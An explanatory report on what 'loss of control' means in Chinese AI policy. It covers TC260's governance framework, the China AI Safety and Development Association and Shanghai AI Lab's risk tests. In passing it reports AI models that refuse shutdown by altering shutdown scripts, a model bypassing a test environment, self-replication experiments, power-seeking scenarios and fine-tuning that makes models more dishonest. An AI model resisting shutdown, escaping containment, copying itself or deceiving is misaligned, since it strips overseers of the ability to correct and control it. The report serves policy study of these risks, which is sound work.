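# Loss of control in China's AI Safety Governance Framework and its AI Safety and Development Association

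## What "loss of control" means in Chinese policy, and who writes the documents

Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. Since 2024, bodies guided by the Chinese state have included this risk in their documents on AI. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. TC260, a national standards committee, published it in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026. In February 2025, a group of Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) to represent China to other countries' government-backed AI safety institutes. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control.

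The wording matters because China and the United States build most of the world's leading AI, and each tries to work out what the other is worried about. The two governments have more to negotiate over if they mean the same thing by "loss of control" than if the Chinese term mostly covers faulty robots or the Communist Party's hold on technology. The problem also extends beyond American laboratories. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

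### A definition to compare with

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people can regain control only at enormous cost, or not at all. The second condition excludes ordinary cases in which a system does something its user did not want and someone then fixes it or turns it off.

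Bengio and colleagues also narrow the definition to "active" loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. They set aside the "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising control. Active loss of control requires all three of the following: a system capable of undermining control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the access to do harm. One of their examples of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend, is a system resisting shutdown to keep pursuing an unintended goal. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but a single model that ignores a stop command does not by itself meet the definition. Experts disagree widely about how likely active loss of control is, and some think it implausible.

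China nominated a member of the panel that commented on drafts of the report, and two Tsinghua University scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were among the report's senior advisers, so the definition is not purely Western. Their involvement does not commit the Chinese government to the text.

English usage is not settled either. For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found that some definitions include failures already happening, while others apply only to far more advanced AI. It proposed a three-band scale. "Deviation" is harm too small or too easily stopped to count as a national emergency, "bounded" loss of control is great damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is human extinction. Bengio and colleagues' definition roughly covers the upper two bands. Chinese usage covers all three and, in places, includes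 things outside the scale.

### Three Chinese words

The Chinese for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), an everyday word that also applies to a skidding car. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, found no Chinese definition specific to AI. Li's entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual work from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, therefore starts from general usage, in which the word means that a thing stops working according to rules or human wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it. Under Li's own definition, an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate according to human-intended objectives or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene; either condition is enough.

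That "or" makes the definition far wider than the international one. A chatbot that invents a court case meets it by failing its intended objective, even though anyone can still switch the chatbot off. Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law. Under "overall control", a state is responsible for an armed group that it organises and equips. The "effective control" test requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. Applied strictly, this second test would class most AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input) as out of control most of the time, since agents are designed to act without an order for each step.

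TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers loss of control in both the small and the large sense. The part on robots and other AI with a physical body lists "single-unit loss of control" (单体失控) among the faults that can throw a group of warehouse robots or connected vehicles into disorder. Here *shikong* means malfunction. Elsewhere, a box cites industry reports that some models, when told to shut down, refused to stop, altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued the task. That case is much closer to what Bengio and colleagues have in mind, but the box does not use the word *shikong*. It is headed "unintended autonomous behaviour" and describes new challenges to "controllability" and "interruptibility". A reader who searched the risk list only for *shikong* would therefore miss the shutdown case.

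"Loss of control" can also refer to dangerous knowledge getting into the wrong hands, without any AI acting on its own. The 2025 framework, which Li quotes, has an entry on loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The entry concerns terrorists misusing that knowledge.

*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", has its own history in Chinese policy, although it looks like the opposite of *shikong*. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it a consistent theme of Chinese AI policy whose meaning "can vary widely". It may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

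Tests cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* illustrate the political sense. Leading Chinese models refused or evaded questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi, or answered with the state's framing. Such models are under political control whether or not they would obey a shutdown command. The domestic sense concerns dependence on foreign technology. TC260 does not use the word *kekong* for this in its 2026 risk list, but it warns that "certain countries" may use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software, tools and services. It classes this as an "inherent" risk, along with models that refuse to shut down.

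In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Carnegie Endowment researchers Sheehan and Singer (2025) connect the political sense of "loss of control" to the technical one. They read the 2025 framework as reflecting, among other fears, the risk that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". This seems right, since an AI system that nobody controls is also outside the party's control, which gives the party its own reason to fear the scenario in the international definition. But a model can also be outside the party's control while still under human control, for example when it does what a dissident asks. A policy built to prevent that does little about systems that escape all human control.

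Arcesati is more doubtful, and finds it unclear whether China's leaders are concerned about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before Xi spoke used "human control" more broadly, to mean preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. Losing these would resemble the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set aside.

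The last of the three words, *anquan* (安全), is in the framework's title and means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains this with the compounds for "national security" and "cybersecurity". The word appears twice on the title page of the 2026 framework, and the official English translates it as "Safety" in the document's name and "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Some translators give both meanings. Jeffrey Ding's *ChinAI #343*, a translation of a Chinese think tank's report, uses "safety/security".

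English speakers tend to use "AI safety" for harm that comes from the system itself and "AI security" for attacks by hostile people. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, and TC260 lists hallucinations, poisoned training data and foreign supply cut-offs together as *anquan* risks. The word is also politically important because balancing development and *anquan* is one of Xi's core messages. An official who promises *anquan* in AI may have any of this in mind.

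### Who writes the documents

Sheehan and Singer describe the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC guides the framework but leaves the writing to the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts many of China's technical standards for AI. For the 2026 version, TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, research institutes and companies, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, co-released the 2025 version, whose acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. Because technical experts write the text under a regulator's supervision, it is good evidence of what China's AI policy community takes seriously, but weaker evidence of what the top leadership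 takes seriously.

On March 20, 2026, TC260 announced a working group on AI *anquan*, with leaders from both fields the word covers, safety and security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) describes the group in detail. The chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and called for anticipating frontier risks at the group's first meeting. The vice-chairs come from CNCERT, a think tank, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a centre that evaluates information security.

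The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology separately runs a national vulnerability database, and its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests AI models. In February 2026 CAICT added a "frontier safety" category to its benchmark, covering model self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these topics, and Concordia AI could not tell when the rest would follow.

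Not all state-linked experts rank the risk highly. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of loss of control from human-level AI in a long report on AI safety, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term.

The party leadership stands above all of these. Its members set the vocabulary and the direction, and leave ministries, committees and companies to work out what these mean in practice.

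### From speech to law

These texts differ greatly in force. Arranged roughly from political signal to statute, they look like this:

| Type of text | Who issues it | Example | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's speech | Party leadership | Xi's address of July 2026 | Political direction |
| Framework | TC260, under CAC guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance |
| Practice guide | TC260's secretariat | Draft guide on AI applications, January 2026 | Practical advice linked to standards |
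| Technical standard | Standards bodies such as TC260 | Labelling of AI-generated content | Varies; some standards are binding |
| Regulation | Regulators such as the CAC | Ban on AI partners for minors | Binding |
| Statute | National legislature | Cybersecurity Law | Binding |

The framework is near the top of this table, among the documents with the least legal force. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that the framework is not mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick (标尺) when they supervise companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Wen added that customers will put more trust in companies that follow the guidance voluntarily.

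In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre concedes in the same report that there is still no routine professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, or of the strength of safety guardrails.

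The framework also has influence through the documents that follow from it. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and rules much faster. Some evidence supports this. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Practice guides fall between the framework and standards. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026) defines them as standards-related technical documents that offer practical guidance.

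Legislation has moved more slowly. China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added an article on AI, under which the state will support research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and *anquan* oversight. *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article sits in a chapter on general actions by the state. It is therefore a poor basis for requiring anything of developers. A foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, but no such law exists yet.

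China's binding AI rules have so far dealt mostly with control in the political sense. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of these rules, with privacy, discrimination and labour as secondary concerns. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 regulators were still occupied mainly with information security and content, and much less with advanced AI escaping human control. The closest to an exception is a set of guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other departments issued in May 2026. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, but the phrase could refer to an agent that crashes as well as one that disobeys instructions.

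## The 2024 framework: one sentence on AI seizing control

TC260 released the first version of the framework on September 9, 2024, at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week in Guangzhou, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) is 27 pages long. It begins with principles, classifies the risks of AI and proposes technical and policy measures against them. It then advises developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public, and ends with a table matching each risk to its countermeasures.

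The framework lists 26 risks, half of them "inherent" and half in "applications". The inherent risks come from models, data and systems, and range from black-box reasoning to foreign restrictions on chip supplies. The application risks are classed as cyberspace, real-world, cognitive or ethical. The last entry, 3.2.4(c), is titled "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future".

In a single sentence, TC260 says that as AI develops quickly, there is a risk of it acquiring external resources on its own, replicating itself, becoming self-aware, seeking external power and "attempting to seize control from humans". TC260 does not define self-awareness or external power, and gives no example or date.

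### The Chinese and English wording

The Chinese sentence is more cautious. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which tracks Chinese media and official language, translated it within days of the release. In Colville's translation, "it is not ruled out" that AI will do the first four things on the list "and bring the risk of seeking to compete with humans for control".

So the official English states that a risk exists, while the Chinese states only that the possibility cannot be ruled out. The English also puts all five items in one list, whereas in the Chinese the first four are things that might happen and the struggle for control is the danger they would bring. "Compete" is also milder than "seize", since humans might win a competition.

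The hedge was deliberate, because it survived the next revision. The Chinese text of the 2025 version, which Tsinghua CISS reprinted, still has 不排除 ("not ruled out") where the official English has "may". The sentence is still meaningful, since TC260 could have left the scenario out but chose to include it in a document that it also published in English. But the Chinese wording doesn't support reading "there is a risk" as a Chinese forecast.

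### Why it is an "ethical" risk

The two other ethical risks are discrimination, where AI profiles people and treats groups unequally, and disruption of the "traditional social order", which covers changing views of employment, fertility and education. Both concern AI's effects on relations among people. Grouping them with an AI that seizes control makes the latter look like an extreme case of social upheaval, though an engineer might have classed it as a technical failure.

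The placement is awkward by the framework's own logic. TC260 traces AI risks to technical flaws and to misuse, abuse and malicious use, but no one is misusing an AI that gathers resources unprompted. This scenario would fit better among the inherent risks, which already include, under explainability, the risk that developers may struggle to correct unpredictable outputs quickly.

Some Chinese policy researchers seem to treat loss of control as an ethics topic, so its placement under "ethical risks" does not imply that TC260 thought it unserious. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a set of slides from the China Center for Information Industry Development, a state think tank, lists loss of control as one of five ethical risks of AI, along with discrimination and harm to individual rights. The placement still has a practical drawback, because TC260 organises its technical measures by category, and the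 measures under "ethical risks" mostly address other problems.

The English phrase "loss of control" appears only once in the document, and not in this entry. It is in 3.2.2(a), which covers AI used in finance, energy, telecommunications, transport and services such as medical diagnosis. That section lists loss of control with degraded performance and interruption as possible results of improper use or outside attack. A self-driving car that swerves after someone tampers with it would be an example. The car has no aims of its own, and an engineer can repair it. Searching the 2024 text for "loss of control" as evidence of concern about AI takeover therefore leads to the wrong passage.

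### Countermeasures

The closing table lists only one technical countermeasure for the seizure scenario, 4.2.4(b). It calls for "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" in AI systems used by government departments, critical infrastructure and fields that directly affect public safety and health. The other technical measure for ethical risks, 4.2.4(a), covers filtering training data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination.

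The table is not very careful. For failures in energy or transport, it offers only a measure on tracing the end use of AI to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. A thin entry in it may reflect hasty drafting more than a considered view. It is fairer to search the whole document for anything that would help, and these are the nearest candidates:

| Provision | What TC260 asks for | Limits as an answer to the seizure scenario |
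| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2.4(b) | Emergency controls on AI in key sectors | Leaves out models in laboratories and in ordinary commercial use |
| 5.1 | Registration of systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, with protection throughout their life cycle | Gives no threshold and does not describe the protection |
| 5.6 | Research on explainability and error correction | Sets a research goal, with no condition for release |
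| 5.7 | Incident reporting, emergency plans and drills | Covers AI incidents in general, with no plan for this one |
| 6.1(d) | "Effective and reliable alignment algorithms" from developers | Gives no way to tell whether alignment has worked |
| 6.1(f) | Commercial versions that can revert to earlier ones | Does nothing about copies the developer does not hold |
| 6.3(h) | Human authorisation and control of AI in key sectors | Addresses users, who usually cannot change the model |
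| 6.3(i) | Ability to switch quickly to human or traditional methods | Keeps a service running without stopping the AI |

The registration proposal in 5.1 is the most promising because it depends partly on a system's capability and extends to research and testing, before the public has access. The alignment clause is the only one under which developers would shape a model's goals. It is meant to keep "value and ethical risks" controllable, and TC260 classes the seizure scenario as an ethical risk, so the clause as written covers it. But the same item starts with bias in models and algorithms, which may be all the drafters meant.

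The 2024 framework omits most of what a developer would need. TC260 asks for regular safety tests and mentions sandboxes (closed test environments), but does not ask anyone to test whether a model can copy itself or obtain computing power without permission. It sets no level of capability at which a developer should stop training or hold back a release, and no limits on the money, accounts or computing power a system may acquire for itself. "Emergency management and control" could include an off switch, but the text never mentions one. The clearest demand for human control, in 6.3(h), applies to hospitals, ministries and other users in key sectors, while the companies that build the models have no equivalent duty.

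Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, reached a similar view that autumn. In *AI Safety in China #17* (2024), it wrote that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks". But it credited the framework with calling for explainability research, sharing of incident information and international cooperation on standards.

### Does losing control require self-awareness?

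Self-awareness is the odd item in the list. It could mean consciousness, where the system has experiences and a sense of itself, or it could mean knowledge of its own situation, such as the fact that it is an AI model, that its files are on a certain server or that someone is testing it. A system could have this knowledge without being conscious. TC260 does not indicate which meaning it intends.

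To acquire resources, a program needs access, some skill and a task that goes better with more money or computing power, but it doesn't need consciousness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists earning or seizing such resources among the capabilities that could undermine human control, along with evading oversight, persuasion and cyberattacks, but does not list self-awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, both now well out of date, did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but had more mixed results on other tasks relevant to replication.

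Self-replication depends even less on an inner life. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, and they aren't thought to have one. An AI model does need some working knowledge of itself to do this, because it has to find its own files and get the copy running. eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* (2025) describes experiments with Meta's Llama 3.1 and other models in which researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems had copied themselves without human help.

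The AI Safety Book's chapter *Rogue AIs* explains that an AI might seek more control over its surroundings as a means to whatever it is trying to achieve. For example, an agent told to keep a service online at all costs would benefit from having extra servers and administrator rights, and from making sure that nobody can switch it off. It could pursue all of these without wanting power for its own sake.

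Self-knowledge matters most when a system tries to take control from people, because it can overcome their opposition more easily if it knows that they are watching it and can shut it down. *AI Awareness* (2025) argues for this reason that awareness makes loss of control worse, since an aware system can "actively strategize around our controls". The paper also warns that a sudden gain in self-awareness might bring new motives or cleverer deception, which existing safety training would not cover. This is a good reason to watch for awareness, but the argument about strategy requires only that a system can use information about itself, whether or not it is conscious. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) shows how researchers can study this ability without settling whether machines are conscious. It lists situational awareness, a system's grasp of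 its own circumstances, among the observable behaviours to measure, along with deception and deliberate underperformance in tests.

Of the five items, only self-awareness could require consciousness. Bengio writes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that the danger may come when an AI system can act autonomously in the world with no human checking whether its actions are acceptable. A regulator could find out whether this is the case much more easily than whether a system is self-aware. Someone who read the Chinese sentence as a sequence might wait for signs of self-awareness before worrying about power-seeking, and might never recognize them, because there is no agreed test for machine consciousness.

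The list also omits loss of control caused by people, which doesn't require an AI to seize anything. TC260's sentence describes only the AI's actions, but the Singapore Consensus points out that people could bring about loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

### How people read the sentence, and where it may have come from

Coverage on the day emphasised other parts of the framework. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024), a report for readers who follow regulation, led with the grading of AI applications and the tracing of AI services. It quoted Gao Lin, who headed the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, calling the framework one of the government's "landmark achievements". Colville, writing for the China Media Project, did highlight the sentence on AI seizing control, but called it a "final flourish" after a long list of risks that experts anywhere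 would recognise, and described the whole document as a roadmap or "even a wishlist".

People who work on AI safety gave it more weight. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter that the framework had "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of Chinese bodies doing work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes, named loss of human control among a handful of risks in its short summary of the framework. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither indicates that the subject takes up only one sentence in 27 pages. In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* placed self-aware AI among the "derivative" risks of the 2024 version, which had no such category.

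The framework may also have been intended for foreign readers. TC260 presented it as a way to implement China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and published it in Chinese and English. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless judge that the framework project is mainly domestic, partly because the first version led to Chinese technical standards. The finished standards they mention cover the labelling of AI-generated content, so they are not evidence that anyone in China acted on the sentence about AI seizing control.

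Nobody has publicly identified who wrote the sentence, but the ideas in it were already circulating in Chinese institutions, including TC260. The committee published a preliminary draft of its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) in October 2023 and the final text the following February. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an initial draft mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI. When TC260 began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard in May 2024, the first draft of that standard left out long-term risks. Four months later, TC260 named a more dramatic risk in a non-binding framework. The committee may have been more willing to raise such risks where companies would not have to comply, but two documents are limited evidence.

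Other possible influences date from the same months. In March 2024, Chinese and foreign scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on red lines that covered replication and power-seeking by AI. In July, Xinhua ran an article on AI agents that might deceive people, subvert safety measures and escape control. *AI Safety in China #17* reports that the article drew on a *Science* paper by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and others. These influences could account for most of the list, though not obviously for self-awareness. The nearest Chinese parallel to self-awareness may be CAICT's safety benchmark, which by April 2024 was apparently testing whether AI models appealed for rights.

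## The China AI Safety and Development Association

Five months after TC260 released the first framework, China presented a separate body to discuss AI risks with other countries. Eight institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on February 11, 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar who chaired the event, introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. His centre at Tsinghua, the Institute for AI International Governance, helped organise the launch and published an account of it, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

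### Members and leading figures

DigiChina found eight members on the association's website:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
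- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

The last two are think tanks under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Neither TC260 nor the CAC is on the list, so the body that meets foreign institutes is separate from the one that writes the framework, though their members overlap. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI *anquan*, appears on the association's website as head of the Shanghai laboratory, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

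CCID is the surprising member. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews, describes it as a small player in international AI policy. According to the paper, CCID's work includes research for the government, services for the military industry and support for industry associations, including the one for semiconductors. The paper suggests that CCID may be there to coordinate or to advocate for development.

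Development also comes first in the association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), whereas the English name puts safety first. Singer and colleagues think the difference may be deliberate, with safety stressed to foreigners and development at home. "Network" is also more accurate than "association". Five days before the launch, DigiChina could find no director and no clear sign of a secretariat, only an English-language website with Tsinghua as the main contact point. A Chinese policy blogger who attended side events in Paris called it a "loose network without a secretariat or executive body" in Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*.

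Its influence therefore depends on its people. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, gives it scientific standing. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads Tsinghua CISS, has been its main public voice, although Singer and colleagues did not find Fu's name on the association's website. Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation also directs Beijing-AISI, a city-level safety institute that is not a member.

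### Origins and ties to the government

Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risks since the late 2010s. Singer and colleagues trace the plan for a national institute to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced theirs. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. The next month, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The plenum did not specify which risks the system should cover, but some people took the call as a sign that the leadership might support an institute.

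Several groups then tried to become that institute. New organisations opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. In September 2024, five months before the launch in Paris, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". By bringing existing institutions together, the government avoided choosing a winner. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes as networks. The events of 2024 are also consistent with the Geopolitechs blogger's more critical reading of the design, that China's research institutions lacked unified leadership on AI safety and that the government had not fully decided on its approach.

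The association's exact tie to the government is unclear. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", and the Institute for AI International Governance used almost the same words, but neither named a ministry. Singer and colleagues suspected the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the powerful economic planning agency. Later evidence supports this. An NDRC official publicly confirmed the government's backing, according to AI Frontiers, and the head of an NDRC centre for innovation spoke at the association's main event in July 2025.

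Despite its backing, the association still had no dedicated staff, separate budget or Chinese-language website in October 2025, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest in AI Frontiers.

### What the association says about losing control

On its website, as quoted by DigiChina, the association describes itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions ...". This role is diplomatic and is not tied to any particular risk.

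The document it shared in Paris, an initiative on international cooperation, is more specific. Singer and colleagues reprint its main text in English and Chinese. Neither version contains "loss of control" or *shikong*, and neither mentions AI systems that deceive people, copy themselves or resist shutdown. The closest passage, in the third of six proposals, is a call for scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines and to set "early warning thresholds" for AI whose dangers could be catastrophic or existential. This covers an AI takeover, which would be an existential risk, and a pandemic that terrorists engineered with AI's help, which might be one, but the passage mentions neither.

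As with the first TC260 framework, the Chinese version of this passage is weaker than the English. It asks for early warning (预警) about such systems and does not mention "thresholds". Unlike a threshold, an early warning does not require anyone to decide in advance how much capability is too much.

The first proposal contains the strongest demand, that the international community keep track of the most advanced systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". People would need to stop a model from operating if they were losing control of it, but the initiative does not define a dangerous model or assign anyone to stop one. *Kekong* ("controllable") appears twice in the Chinese text, both times in the stock phrase "safe, controllable and reliable".

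The speeches at the launch were even vaguer, at least in the Institute for AI International Governance's summary. Yao spoke of "many risks and challenges" and the need for cooperation. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, set out five levels of artificial general intelligence, ending in self-perception and consciousness. He hoped for development that is "safe, controllable, and free of hallucinations", which groups control of human-level AI with a common chatbot fault.

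In the hosts' published summary, only two speakers raised loss of control directly, and both were foreign guests. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of a Canadian think tank, argued that the "potential loss of control over frontier AI" depends on coordination among the countries with the most advanced technology. Tegmark warned of existential risks from uncontrolled systems and wanted powerful AI to pass safety evaluations before deployment. The Chinese speakers may have said more than the summary includes, but the hosts chose what to publish.

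Fu addressed the dangers of future systems in an opinion article the day after the launch. According to Singer and colleagues, Fu also defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. He conceded that open models are easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. This argument is reasonable for detecting faults but weaker for loss of control, because nobody can recall a model once others have copies of it.

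### Activities in Shanghai in 2025 and 2026

The association's largest public event so far was a plenary session at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on July 26, 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference called it the first WAIC plenary focused on AI safety and reported that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there about misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yao, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and David Patterson, all Turing Award winners, took part with more than 20 other experts, according to the Chinese security news site Secrss. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and the state broadcaster CGTN advertised the theme in *Live* (2025) as "AI Development and Security", although the association's English name uses "Safety".

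At the plenary, CAICT and three other members released a framework of safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. It extended the commitments that CAICT's industry alliance had published in December 2024, adding promises on international cooperation and preventing risks from frontier AI (the most advanced models). AI Frontiers judged the additions slight and noted that DeepSeek, which had signed the first set, was missing from the second round. Elsewhere at the conference, the association hosted panels where Chinese and foreign experts discussed systemic risks from AI agents and technical ways to verify international agreements.

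A year later, on July 18, 2026, the association held a smaller, more technical closed-door dialogue. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao opened the dialogue by presenting Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory described a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards.

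According to an organiser's own account, Yao, a Chinese leader of the association, listed three categories of risk from frontier AI: "misuse, long-horizon loss of control, and cognitive erosion". The account does not explain "long-horizon". AI researchers usually apply the term to long tasks with many steps, which would make this a risk from agents that work for hours or days with little supervision, but it could also refer to the distant future. "Cognitive erosion" seems similar to the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set aside, in which people gradually stop using their own judgment. The association has not adopted Yao's classification in any published position.

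The same account lists research on evaluating frontier AI first among the association's plans, ahead of standards and international dialogue, which is a small shift from its diplomatic role in 2025. However, the association's members, rather than the association itself, produced the evaluations presented that evening.

### Diplomacy and genuine concern

Singer and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that the association's main function was to represent China abroad, and that it did not itself test frontier models or seem set up to do so. They nevertheless thought catastrophic risk was more central to it than to many newer institutes. France and India, for example, had announced theirs without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. Singer and colleagues thought the Chinese government probably supported the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.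 This fits the association's timing, since other countries had just formed a network of safety institutes without China, and its website, which most Chinese citizens would struggle to read.

The experts may still be sincere, since they gave such warnings before the association existed and have also given them in China. At WAIC in July 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and said, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." In 2021, the science ministry's advisory body, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xue later signed a *Science* article with Yao, Bengio and others that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Zeng signed the 2023 statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and warned the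 UN Security Council about extinction risk the same year.

The association's leading figures are much blunter when they speak for themselves than the association is in its documents. Eight institutions and an unnamed government sponsor probably had to agree to the Paris text, and "existential risks" may have been the strongest wording they would all accept. Foreign officials will learn more about what Yao or Zeng believes about loss of control from their own speeches and papers. The association's documents are a better guide to what a semi-official Chinese body was willing to endorse in early 2025.

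It is less certain whether the experts can influence policy. According to the Carnegie paper of October 2025, the association had taken "little substantive action" on risks of potentially global scale, though its members' testing work showed promise. A 44-page report published in January 2026 by CAICT, a member of the association, mentions it in only one sentence, about a side event, which suggests that the association has a low profile even among its own members.

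### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

Shanghai AI Lab has gone further than the association in making loss of control measurable. In July 2025 it released *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which sorted recent models into green, yellow and red zones for seven kinds of risk. No model crossed a red line. On self-replication and on strategic deception, most models were green, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were yellow.

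An updated edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tests to Chinese and American models. It covers models available up to the end of January 2026, many of which developers have since replaced. Liu and colleagues write that "undetected scheming could lead to loss of control".

**Strategic deception.** The new experiments examined how ordinary training could make a model dishonest by accident. Liu and colleagues took four models with public weights and trained them further on answers that contained errors in mathematics, code or medicine. The models became more dishonest on unrelated subjects too, and subtle errors sometimes had as much effect as severe ones. When the researchers mixed faulty medical answers into clean training data, making up only 1% of the mix, dishonesty still rose by about 30 percentage points in Alibaba's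 Qwen3-235B and 24 in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. The models also became less honest when trained on conversations rated highly by simulated users with biases.

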